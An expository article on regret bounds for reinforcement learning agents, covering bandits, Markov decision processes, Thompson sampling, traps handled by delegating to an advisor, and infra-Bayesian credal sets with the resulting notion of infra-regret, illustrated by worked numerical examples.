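# Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agents

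## Learning agents, regret and hypotheses that are sets of distributions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. An agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward, and over time it should come to act nearly as well as if it had known from the start how its environment works. Regret bounds are theorems that limit how much reward the agent loses while learning. Most of them assume that one of the agent's starting hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented in 2020, weakens that assumption. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, and a hypothesis is true if the real probabilities always lie within the set.

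### The loop of actions and observations

In each round the agent picks an action from a fixed set and receives an observation. The history is the list of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a distribution over actions, after any history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations.

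Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, illustrates this with a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. In the easy case, the three levers release seeds with fixed probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. But an environment may depend on the past in any way. For example, a lever might work only if the bird did not step on it last time. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history. If the bird begins by tossing a fair coin to choose between levers 1 and 2, the history "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Multiplying by the probability of each further action and outcome gives the probability of a longer history. These probabilities determine the expected reward of the policy in that environment.

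Each round brings a reward between 0 and 1, and there are two usual ways to add the rewards up. With a fixed horizon T the total is simply the sum over T rounds. An agent with no last round needs something else, since an infinite sum may diverge, and the standard remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

(1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The agent's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. At γ = 0.99 this is 100 rounds, which carry about 63% of the total weight. Letting γ approach 1 corresponds to letting T grow.

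When the probability of each outcome depends only on the action just taken, the problem is a stochastic bandit. A Markov decision process adds a state that the agent's actions can change and that affects what happens next.

### Regret on a two-armed bandit

Take a bandit with two levers that pay 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.7, and otherwise pay nothing. Someone who knew these rates would always pull the better lever and expect 0.7T over T rounds. The regret of a policy is its expected shortfall from that figure:

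regret = T × (expected reward of the best arm) − (expected total reward of the policy)

Always pulling the worse arm costs 0.2 a round, or 200 over a thousand rounds. Alternating between the arms costs 0.1 a round.

An agent can learn something and still do badly. Suppose it tries each lever once, then sticks for good with the one that paid, tossing a coin if there was a tie. It ends up on the worse lever with probability 0.15 (the worse one paid and the better one did not) plus 0.25 (a tie and an unlucky toss). It therefore has a 40% chance of losing 0.2 a round forever, which is an expected loss of about 80 over a thousand rounds, and its regret grows in proportion to T. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per round tends to zero. To achieve this, it must keep exploring to some extent while mostly using the lever that looks best.

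The policy "always pull the second lever" has zero regret on this bandit, but if the two rates are swapped, its regret grows by 0.2 a round. A useful regret bound therefore has to hold for every environment in some class, and much of what the theorem establishes depends on which class is chosen.

### Why a complete hypothesis is out of reach

The class of two-lever bandits with fixed rates is easy to write down. If the real levers have fixed rates, the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, and the learning problem is realizable. Assuming realizability may be reasonable for a game or a simulation. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider it unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, mainly because the hypotheses would be too large. An exact Markov description of the world would need an astronomical number of states. Any family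 of distributions that included exact physical law would also be too large to work with, because the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's.

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the post that opened the theory, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa add that the world contains the agent itself and can contain other agents that are more complex than it is. Other agents cause trouble even when everyone has enough computing power. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe Alice and Bob, who play a known game and each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not itself belong to H. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in H, Bob needs a strategy outside H to do well, and none of Alice's hypotheses describes him. Finding a natural class that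 contains strategies that learn to do well against all its members is called the grain of truth problem, and Kosoy and Pathak consider it open despite some progress.

The argument from size is weaker than it sounds. Pathak granted in an online comment that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself, but doubted that learning always requires an exact simulation. The bandit example partly supports this doubt, because an agent that needs only a lever's average payout does not need to model the machinery behind it. The agent does need some fact about the lever to stay constant, such as its payout rate. If the true environment lies outside the hypothesis class, a learner may still do well, but a theorem that assumes realizability no longer covers it.

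Diffractor and Vanessa therefore want an agent to behave well without a full description of its environment, assuming only that the environment has some simple property the agent can exploit. Their example is a sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0. The remaining bits may come from a process too complex for the agent to model, so that every precise hypothesis it can compute is wrong. The claim "every other bit is 0" is still true, and it lets the agent predict half of the bits. Mathematically, this claim is the set of all probability distributions over bit sequences that satisfy it.

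### Two urns and the credal set

Decision theorists used sets of distributions long before anyone applied them to learning agents. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis, explains them through the Ellsberg paradox. Urn I contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and experimenters ask people how much they value four bets. Let q be the probability that the ball from urn II is red.

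| Bet | Pays $100 if | Value with one probability q | Value with q anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | urn I gives red | $50 | $50 |
| B | urn I gives black | $50 | $50 |
| C | urn II gives red | $100 × q | $40 |
| D | urn II gives black | $100 × (1 − q) | $40 |

People usually value A and B equally, and C and D equally, but value C less than A. No single probability q produces this pattern, because the values of C and D always add up to $100. At least one of them is therefore worth $50 or more, so they cannot both be worth less than A and B.

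The last column uses a different rule. The agent holds an interval of probabilities for red and values each bet by the probability in the interval that is worst for that bet. For a bet on red, that is the lowest probability, 0.4. For a bet on black, it is the highest, 0.6, which gives black a probability of 0.4. Both bets are therefore worth $40. A wider interval lowers both values, to $0 if the agent considers any mix possible. This kind of uncertainty, to which the agent assigns no probabilities, is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

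A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. If Ψ is a credal set and f is the reward as a function of the outcome, the worst-case expectation of f is the minimum, over all distributions μ in Ψ, of the ordinary expectation of f under μ. The agent takes the decision with the highest worst-case expectation. Mathematically, this is a zero-sum game against an opponent who picks the distribution after seeing the decision. Kosoy cautions that the opponent only represents aversion to the unquantifiable part of the risk.

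Whether people are right to prefer urn I is an old dispute. John Maynard Keynes compared two such urns in 1921 and held that the chance was one half for both, but that the argument for this had more weight for the known urn (the passage appears in the *Decision under Uncertainty survey*, 2019). A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by a single distribution, can reply that the experiments only show people making a mistake. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge the substantial theory behind the Bayesian position, but point out that the worst-case rule also follows from natural axioms about preferences. The experiments matter less for learning theory, where sets are attractive because a set can be true of a world that no distribution available to the agent describes.

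Requiring the set to be convex (closed under mixing) does not change the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent knows only that urn II has either 30 or 70 red balls. The convex version adds every probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected reward under a mixture of two distributions is a weighted average of their expected rewards, so it is never below the smaller of the two. The minimum, which determines the agent's decisions, therefore stays at $30 for either colour. Requiring the set to be closed doesn't change the minimum either, since it only adds the limits of distributions already in the set. Intuitively, an opponent free to use either distribution could toss a coin to choose between them, and the outcomes would then follow the mixture.

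Tossing a coin can also help the agent. With q anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either colour guarantees only a 40% chance of winning. An agent that picks the colour by a fair coin wins with probability 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 for every q. A Bayesian never gains by randomizing like this. The benefit depends on a coin that the opponent can neither predict nor influence. Diffractor and Vanessa were unwilling to assume such a coin, so they use deterministic policies and treat any random number generator as part of the environment.

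### Laws

A credal set describes one uncertain outcome. When an agent acts, the outcome depends on its action, so a hypothesis becomes a law, which assigns a credal set over outcomes to each action. Appel and Kosoy call a law a model, and other papers call it a hypothesis or a belief function. An ordinary bandit is the case where every set contains a single distribution.

For example, a law for two levers might allow the first to give a reward of 1 with any probability from 0.45 to 0.55 and the second with any probability from 0.3 to 0.9. The worst-case expected rewards are 0.45 and 0.3, so the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 0.45 a round, the law's maximin value, by always pulling the first lever. An environment is consistent with the law if, after every history and for every action, its outcome distribution lies in the set for that action. The second lever's probability may therefore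 be 0.9 for a year and then drop to 0.3, or it may depend on what the agent did last week. Appel and Kosoy have in mind cases such as a household robot. Its own movements follow fixed probabilities well enough, but the people around it fit only a set of distributions and may react to the robot in ways that are hard to foresee.

An agent with a class of laws does not know which law is true, but it can learn this from experience. It also does not know which distribution within the true law the next outcome will follow, and experience may never settle that. Suppose urn II has either 30 or 70 red balls and nobody ever changes the contents. The natural class then has two laws, each with one distribution, and repeated draws with replacement soon distinguish them. If somebody may refill the urn before every draw with anything from 30 to 70 red balls, there is one law containing a whole interval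 of distributions, and past draws give no assurance about the next. The convexity argument applies only within a law. Merging the two separate laws into one interval would prevent the agent from learning which of them is true.

The realizability assumption is thus weaker, requiring only that some law in the class be true of the environment, though several may be. The law that permits every outcome for every action is true of all environments but usually guarantees nothing of interest, so a class's usefulness depends on its narrower laws. Regret also changes meaning, because the learner's performance is compared with the maximin value of a true law instead of the best value achievable in the actual environment.

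When actions have lasting consequences, a law can assign a credal set to each policy instead of each action, with whole histories as the outcomes. Interaction in separate episodes fits the simpler scheme directly if we treat the choice of a policy for the entire episode as the "action" and everything that happens in the episode as the "outcome".

### Origins, and the objects beyond credal sets

Kosoy and Pathak trace the term credal set to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory of imprecise probability to Peter Walley. Kosoy and Appel wanted a theory of reinforcement learning outside the realizable setting, which this earlier work did not provide ready-made. They published their sequence of posts in August 2020 after working together for five months. Appel says that Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas and theorems, while he wrote the text and worked out the proof sketches.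 Kosoy was then pursuing a research programme on AI alignment through learning theory, and she was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when Filan (2021) interviewed her about the sequence. adamShimi, who reviewed the posts in January 2021, found them dense and hard to follow. A note on the opening post now refers newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) instead. The regret bounds for bandits came later, in Kosoy's thesis and in the papers with Appel and Pathak.

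The 2020 theory uses objects more general than credal sets so that an agent does not regret its own plans halfway through. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the difficulty with an example. The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in, with Knightian uncertainty about which. In the first environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

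Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly right. If the agent also plans to say "tails" on heads, its expected reward is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. If it plans to say "heads" on heads, its expected rewards are 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. Before the toss, the plan to always say "tails" is therefore better. If the coin then lands heads and the agent keeps only the two environments, forgetting the tails branch, saying "heads" earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while saying "tails" earns 0 and 1. Both choices have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to stick to the better plan.

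The fix is to remember what the other branch was worth in each environment, here 0.5 and 0.25. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting object in its simplest form. An a-measure consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a reward function f at λ × (expectation of f under μ) + b. The offset stores the value of branches that can no longer occur. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and it again values f at the lowest value any member gives. Credal sets are the special case where every member has λ = 1 and b = 0.

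The regret results that follow use only credal sets. The trouble in the coin example arises because one unknown environment governs both sides of the coin, so the value of the side that did not come up still affects the choice. In the bandit results, the environment may choose again from the law's sets in every round, and the branches are not linked in this way.

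## What classical and Bayesian reinforcement learning theory guarantees

The theory of laws extends an older theory in which every hypothesis is a single environment. The older theory shows which classes of environments an agent can learn, and how quickly, if the true environment belongs to the class. Its learning rates are the benchmark for results about laws.

### Learnable classes and Bayesian regret

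With discounting, a policy's regret is how far its expected discounted reward falls below the highest that any policy could get in the same environment. It lies between 0 and 1 and behaves like an average loss per round.

A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret tends to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls this property *non-anytime learnability* because the agent may use a different policy for each γ. None of these policies has to be optimal in any environment of the class.

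An agent can learn the class of all bandits with a given finite set of actions by exploring less and less often without ever stopping. By the law of large numbers, each action's observed average reward converges to its true mean, and the reward lost to exploring becomes negligible as the agent looks further ahead. Classes of finite-state processes are also learnable, even if the agent can't observe the state, as long as it can always get from any state to any other.

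A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives each environment a weight. Its Bayesian regret is the weighted average of its regrets:

Bayesian regret of π = sum over environments e of (prior weight of e) × (regret of π in e)

A Bayes-optimal policy minimizes the average regret under the prior. It also maximizes the average expected reward under the prior, since the best reward achievable in each environment doesn't depend on what the agent does.

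If a countable class of environments is learnable and the prior gives every member positive weight, then the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. Their regret, averaged over the prior, cannot exceed that of a family of policies that learns the class, so it cannot stay high in any member, because that would keep the average high. An environment with zero weight doesn't affect the average, so the agent may do arbitrarily badly there. No prior can give positive weight to every member of an uncountable class, such as all two-lever bandits.

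The theorem also applies only in the limit. An agent with a Bayesian regret of 0.001 can still lose all possible reward in an environment with a prior weight of 0.001.

The theorem also does not imply that an agent with a fixed discount factor eventually finds the best action. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent assigns probability p to the case where the unknown lever gives 1. One pull reveals which case holds, so the agent should try the unknown lever if p is above (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This threshold is about 0.091 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.0099 at γ = 0.99. If p = 0.05, the agent with γ = 0.9 never pulls the unknown lever, and if that lever gives 1, the agent loses 0.5 a round forever. The agent with γ = 0.99 tries it immediately.

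Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) note in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that Bayes-optimal agents are generally not asymptotically optimal. Asymptotic optimality fixes one discount function and requires the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value to shrink to zero over time. A Bayes-optimal policy can therefore learn a class in the sense defined above without being asymptotically optimal in it.

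### A choice that cannot be undone

Some classes of environments are not learnable, even with only two members. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives the standard example, which it takes from Marcus Hutter. In one environment, going left in the first round leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every round, and going right leads to hell, with a reward of 0 in every round. The other environment swaps left and right.

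Let p be the probability that a policy goes left in the first round. Its regret is 1 − p in the environment where left is correct, and p in the other. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. This holds for every discount factor, and later observations cannot help, because the agent only finds out which environment it is in after making the choice that determines its regret. Tossing a fair coin gives a regret of exactly 1/2 in both environments, which is the best possible guarantee.

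A Bayesian agent with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 chooses the path that is optimal in the likelier environment. Its Bayesian regret is 0.4, but its regret in the other environment is 1, no matter how patient it is. The theorem about Bayes-optimal policies does not apply because the class isn't learnable. Any larger class that contains both environments is also unlearnable, including the class of all computable environments.

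Hell is a trap, a consequence of an action that the agent can never undo. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways to deal with traps when proving regret bounds. The first is to assume that the environment has none. The second is to divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to the starting state after each episode or compare its reward in each episode with the best it could do from the state its earlier episodes left it in. Under that comparison, an agent that falls into a trap in one episode incurs no regret for it in later ones.

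Neither suits a spaceship or a surgical robot that nobody can train reliably in simulation. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

### How fast an agent can learn a bandit

Theory gives fairly precise regret bounds for problems without traps. Suppose one arm of a K-armed bandit is better than the others by a margin Δ. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so telling the best arm from another takes about 1/Δ² pulls. Over T rounds the agent can pull each arm about T/K times, so it may miss a margin of about √(K/T). It then loses about √(K/T) in reward per round, or √(KT) in total. No algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order on every bandit, and some algorithms achieve this one.

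The √(KT) rate describes the bandit that is hardest for the given T. But on any single bandit, the margin between the best arm and the others stays fixed as evidence accumulates, so good algorithms have regret proportional only to the logarithm of T.

In a linear bandit, each action comes with a known list of d numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Trying one action gives information about others, so the agent can handle infinitely many actions. The best regret rate over T rounds for general sets of actions is d√T, up to logarithmic factors. For some sets it can't be lower. Suppose every action consists of d separate yes-or-no choices. Each choice can change the expected reward by about 1/√T without the agent being able to detect it in T rounds, so the agent may lose about d/√T a round, or d√T in total.

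Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, gets close to these rates. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best in that environment, updates its beliefs and repeats. It therefore tries each arm in proportion to how likely that arm is to be best.

Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that Thompson Sampling's Bayesian regret is at most 14√(KT) for every prior. For some priors every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20, so only the constant can improve. The constant matters in practice, because with two arms the bound falls below 0.2 per round only after about 9,800 rounds. Until then, if the arms' payout rates differ by 0.2 (0.5 and 0.7, for example), the bound is worse than what the agent would lose by always pulling the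 wrong arm.

Bubeck and Liu show that if the agent knows the payout rate of the best arm and a lower limit on its lead over the others, the regret of Thompson sampling stays below a fixed number however long the agent runs.

Bayesian regret is averaged over the agent's own prior, so a bound that holds for every prior is not a bound for every bandit. If the agent starts with one prior and nature draws bandits from another, the bound doesn't apply. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves a bound for Thompson sampling that holds on each bandit separately, with a rate of √(KT ln T), slightly worse than the optimum.

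### Markov decision processes

Mistakes in a Markov decision process can cost more than a single reward. Take a process with S states and A actions, and let each episode last H steps, with T steps in total. Suppose that an episode starts in one of the S states at random, and that the first action determines the chance of reward in all the remaining steps. The agent then faces S separate bandits with A arms each. Each bandit comes up about T/(HS) times, and each play has about H at stake. Adding up the bandit rates gives

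S × H × √(A × T/(HS)) = √(HSAT)

No algorithm can therefore have a lower rate than √(HSAT) on all such processes. Some algorithms published since 2017 match this rate up to logarithmic factors when T is large enough. These results are for processes whose transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode. If the probabilities can differ from step to step, there are H times as many to learn, and the optimal rate rises to H√(SAT).

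Without resets, regret bounds depend on the diameter D instead of the episode length. The diameter is the expected number of steps an agent needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart, taking the quickest route. Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound of order √(DSAT) for this case. A trap makes the diameter infinite because the agent cannot leave it, so any bound of this kind assumes there are no traps. According to *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017), an algorithm based on Thompson sampling has near-optimal regret in this setting if every state is reachable from every other.

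Bayesian analysis can replace the number of states in a regret bound with a measure of how much there is to learn. *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) splits the Bayesian regret into two factors. One is the information the agent's history carries about the environment, which can't exceed what the agent lacked at the start. The other, the information ratio, measures how much reward the agent gives up for the information it gets. For processes that are mixtures of m components, the resulting bound grows with √(mT). An agent can thus still learn quickly in an environment with many states if there are few plausible ways for that environment to behave.

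### Thompson sampling in general environments

Leike and colleagues dropped the assumptions that the agent can see the environment's states and that the same situation ever recurs. Their agent starts with a prior that gives positive weight to every environment in a countable class, such as all computable environments. It draws an environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. If the true environment is in the class, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value tends to zero.

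*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains the intuition by considering what kind of environment the agent draws. If the best policy for the drawn environment is also good in the true one, the agent does well. If the drawn environment has a higher optimal value than the true one, the agent's rewards fall short of the prediction, which is evidence against that environment. If the drawn environment has a lower optimal value, the agent's rewards may not fall short, but the agent will notice when it draws a good environment instead and gets better rewards than the pessimistic one predicted.

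This result gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate is probably impossible for a class this general. It also doesn't solve the problem of traps. An agent that has gone the wrong way in the heaven-and-hell example is asymptotically optimal, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore every trap, in case there is something good inside.

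For total regret to grow more slowly than T, the environment must also be recoverable. This means that if one agent acts as badly as possible until time t and then switches to the best policy, while another follows the best policy throughout, the difference between their prospects from t onward vanishes as t grows. With a fixed discount factor, this is a very strong requirement because the agent doesn't become more patient, so recovery has to become faster and faster. The requirement is more reasonable if the effective horizon grows with time, but more slowly than time itself.

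An agent that eventually becomes optimal can also have high regret along the way. Consider n possible bandits with n + 1 arms each. The first arm always gives reward 1 − ε. In each bandit, a different one of the other arms gives reward 1, and the rest give 0. Over n rounds, a Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the first arm if ε is small, and its regret is εn. Thompson sampling tries the other arms in search of the one with reward 1, and its regret is about n/2. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the regrets are 1 and about 50.

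### Asking an advisor about traps

An agent cannot avoid traps without some prior knowledge of what is dangerous. Kosoy proposes to get this knowledge from an advisor, such as a human operator. In each round, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and observes the advisor's action and its outcome. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the value achievable in the long run, and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε > 0. An advisor can meet these conditions and still perform poorly, so an agent that always delegates can have high regret. For example, in a bandit, where no action is irreversible, an advisor that acts completely at random may qualify.

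Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor. The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling with a safety check:

- The agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of rounds.
- Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to every hypothesis that is still in play. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates.
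- It updates its beliefs after each round and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the heaven-and-hell example, going left is safe under one hypothesis and going right is safe under the other, so the agent delegates the first move to the advisor. If the advisor goes left, the agent can rule out the environment in which left leads to hell. It then needs no more help and never enters the trap.

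For N hypotheses with finitely many states and actions, Kosoy proves that the regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and that the number of delegations is typically of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent with an effective horizon of 10,000 rounds loses at most about a tenth of the reward and typically delegates about ten times. Without traps, Bayesian regret can fall as fast as √(1 − γ), which is about a hundredth at the same horizon, ignoring constants and logarithms.

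The bound grows at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses it contains a factor of 1,000. Even if all the other factors were 1, it would not rule out the agent losing everything until the effective horizon reached 10¹² rounds. The algorithm also isn't anytime, because its settings depend on γ, and the theorem assumes that one of the hypotheses is true of both the environment and the advisor. The result is strong as a proof that learning can be possible despite traps, but it does not yet give a useful figure for a realistic problem.

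The table gives the main rates without constants and logarithmic factors. For delegation, T stands for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

| Problem | Regret over T rounds | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with K arms | √(KT) | Fixed payout distributions |
| Linear bandit with d features | d√T | Reward linear in known features, general action sets |
| Episodic Markov decision process | √(HSAT) | Resets, same transitions at each step, large T |
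| Markov decision process without resets | At least √(DSAT) | Every state reachable from every other |
| Countable class, Thompson sampling | Slower than T, no rate | Recoverable environment, horizon that doesn't grow too fast |
| Traps, with an advisor | T^(3/4) | Finitely many hypotheses, advisor that avoids traps |
| Heaven and hell, no advisor | At least T/2 in one environment | None |

### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

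All the upper bounds in the table assume realizability. They don't imply that an agent that does well on a broad class of environments will also do reasonably well on environments slightly outside it, as a simple example shows.

In each round the agent chooses X or Y and then sees a bit. X gives a reward of 1 and Y gives 0, whatever the bit. The agent's hypothesis class consists of all bandits, so in every hypothesis the probability of each bit depends only on the action just taken. One policy plays Y as long as the bits so far read 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and plays X forever after the first deviation.

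This policy has very low regret on the whole class. If the bits after Y are fair coin tosses, the pattern continues each round with probability 1/2, so the agent plays Y twice on average. In the worst bandit for this policy, 0 comes up about 73% of the time and the agent plays Y about 2.15 times on average. The average total loss is therefore at most about 2.15 rounds' worth of reward, however long the agent runs, which is far less than the √(KT) rate allows. But in an environment that produces 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, the policy plays Y in every round and never gets any reward.

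A regret bound limits behaviour only on histories that some hypothesis makes reasonably likely. If every hypothesis gives a pattern a probability of at most δ, the agent can get no reward after seeing that pattern and still lose at most δT in expectation under any of them. But if the real environment follows a simple rule that none of the hypotheses contains, the pattern can be certain to occur even though every hypothesis makes it extremely unlikely.

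Some noise in the sequence doesn't necessarily prevent the failure. The policy could play Y whenever, among the first n bits, the counts of 0 and 1 differ by at most √n and at most √n adjacent pairs are equal. In a bandit where the agent keeps playing Y, at least half of all adjacent pairs are equal on average, so the condition becomes less and less likely to hold, and regret stays low. An alternating sequence with a few errors still triggers the failure.

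A broader class can still leave out simple sequences. A policy that learns all the finite-state processes described earlier must do well on the alternating sequence, because a two-state process can produce it. But the policy may still fail on the sequence whose nth entry is 1 if no square number larger than 1 divides n, and 0 otherwise. This sequence is easy to describe, yet every finite-state process of this kind gives it a vanishing probability.

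The policy is the contrived part of the argument. Someone has to add the clause about the alternating sequence deliberately, and no standard algorithm contains anything like it. Thompson sampling would play X in every round, because X is the best action under every hypothesis. The example therefore shows only that low regret on the class is not enough to prove that ordinary algorithms avoid this failure. A proof would need some further property of the algorithm.

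### A Bayesian agent that believes false messages

Bayes-optimality is one such property, and it helps in simple cases. Suppose the agent is certain that its actions never affect the bits, and one of its hypotheses gives positive probability to every finite bit sequence. Then a Bayes-optimal agent never plays an action when another is better for both values of the bit. If it did after some history, switching to the better action there would raise its expected reward without changing future bits. This argument holds even when the true sequence is not among the hypotheses.

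The argument fails if the agent considers it possible that its actions matter. Suppose the agent's reward in each round is now 1, minus 0.09 if it plays Y and minus 0.9 if the bit is 1. The bits in the true environment again don't depend on the agent's actions, so the best policy is always to play X. But the bits repeatedly spell out a message in Morse code, saying that the agent's actions haven't mattered so far, but that if it plays Y until round 1,000, it will get a thousand 0s in a row. The agent plays Y until then, and the 0s don't come. The next message contains an apology and the same offer for round 10,000, and so on.

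Whether a Bayes-optimal agent believes the messages depends on its prior. Suppose that for each n there is a hypothesis in which the messages appear and the offer for round 10ⁿ is genuine, and that all other hypotheses make the messages extremely improbable. Let the prior weights of these hypotheses halve from each n to the next. After every broken promise, the hypothesis that the next offer is genuine has half of the remaining probability, so the agent stays willing to try again.

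To estimate the regret roughly, suppose that playing Y in round t has a one-half chance of turning a 1 into a 0 around round 10t. The bad bit reduces reward by ten times as much as playing Y does, so the agent plays Y as long as 5γ^(9t) > 1. For γ close to 1, this holds until round 0.18/(1 − γ), or about 18% of the effective horizon. Those rounds carry about 16% of the total discounted weight, and the agent's regret is about 0.015. The regret is small because playing Y loses little reward. It does not shrink as γ approaches 1, because the number of rounds in which the agent is deceived grows in proportion to the effective horizon.

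The class in this example can be learnable because each promise concerns a finite stretch of time, which becomes negligible for a sufficiently patient agent. The theorem about Bayes-optimal policies doesn't cover the environment that lies forever, because that environment is not in the class.

This time the policy is optimal for the prior, but the prior is contrived. It has to give more probability to hypotheses in which the messages are true than to those in which they are false or mean the opposite. Under a prior that favours simple hypotheses, "obey and be rewarded" shouldn't be much more probable than "disobey and be rewarded", so the agent would have little reason to comply. This is a plausibility argument, not a proof.

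The closest known theorem partly supports it. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane studied Solomonoff induction, an idealized, uncomputable form of Bayesian prediction whose prior covers all computable sequences and favours those with short programs. They showed that its normalized version learns that every other bit is 0, even if the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. So at least one Bayesian predictor can handle the example that Diffractor and Vanessa use to motivate infra-Bayesianism, although guarantees that require a true hypothesis don't cover it. The paper left open what happens if every other bit is 0 with a probability of only 80%, independently of the rest. It also dealt only with prediction. An agent that can be tempted by future rewards can go wrong in more ways, and the theorem doesn't show that a simplicity prior would protect it from the messages.

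## Regret measured against a guaranteed value

For an agent whose hypotheses are laws, the benchmark is a law's maximin value instead of the best reward achievable in the true environment. Infra-regret measures how far the agent can fall short of this maximin value.

### The definition

Let v(M) be the maximin value of a law M, the highest worst-case expected reward of any action. Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a policy π under M over T rounds as

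infra-regret(π, M, T) = maximum over environments e consistent with M of [T × v(M) − expected total reward of π in e]

Since T × v(M) is the same for every e, this equals T × v(M) minus the lowest expected total that π gets in any consistent environment. Kosoy uses this second form in her thesis.

An agent that knew M could guarantee exactly T × v(M). It would earn at least v(M) per round by repeating the best action. It could not guarantee more, because one environment consistent with M always uses the distribution with the lowest expected reward for the agent's action. That environment also ensures that infra-regret is never negative.

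The maximum also covers consistent environments whose distributions change over time or in response to the agent's actions.

The definition has the same form when a law assigns each policy a credal set over whole histories. The benchmark is the highest worst-case expected reward, usually discounted, that any policy achieves. The infra-regret of π is this benchmark minus the worst-case expected reward of π.

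### Two levers and two laws

Suppose an agent has two levers that each give a reward of 1 or 0, and it considers two laws possible. Each law specifies a range for the probability that a lever gives a reward of 1.

| | Left lever | Right lever | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.5 (left) |
| Law 2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 (right) |

Over 1,000 rounds, the policy "always pull left" has an infra-regret of 0 under law 1. Under law 2, the left lever may yield reward at a rate of only 0.1, so the policy can fall 0.5 a round short of the benchmark, or 500 in total.

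Another policy pulls the left lever once, then permanently stays with it if it paid or switches to the right lever if it didn't. Under law 1, the worst case is a rate of 0.5 for left and 0.2 for right. The agent then switches to the wrong lever with probability 0.5, and in that case it loses 0.3 on average in each of the remaining 999 rounds, so its infra-regret is about 150.

Under law 2, the worst case is a left lever that pays at a rate of 0.3 in the first round and 0.1 from then on. The agent then has a 30% chance of settling on the left lever, where it loses 0.5 a round, so its infra-regret is again about 150. If the left lever always pays at its lowest rate, 0.1, the agent usually leaves it at once and loses only about 50 on average. If each lever had to keep a single rate over time, the largest loss would be about 90.

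Both policies have infra-regret that grows in proportion to T under at least one law. The agent can avoid this with a longer test, in which it pulls left for n rounds and then stays with left only if it paid at least 40% of the time. Even if the rates shift in response to past play, the probability that the agent chooses wrongly is at most e^(−0.02n) under either law. With n at about 50 ln T, the infra-regret is at most about 25 ln T. Over 100,000 rounds this is under 300, while the infra-regret of the policy that tests the lever only once can reach about 15,000.

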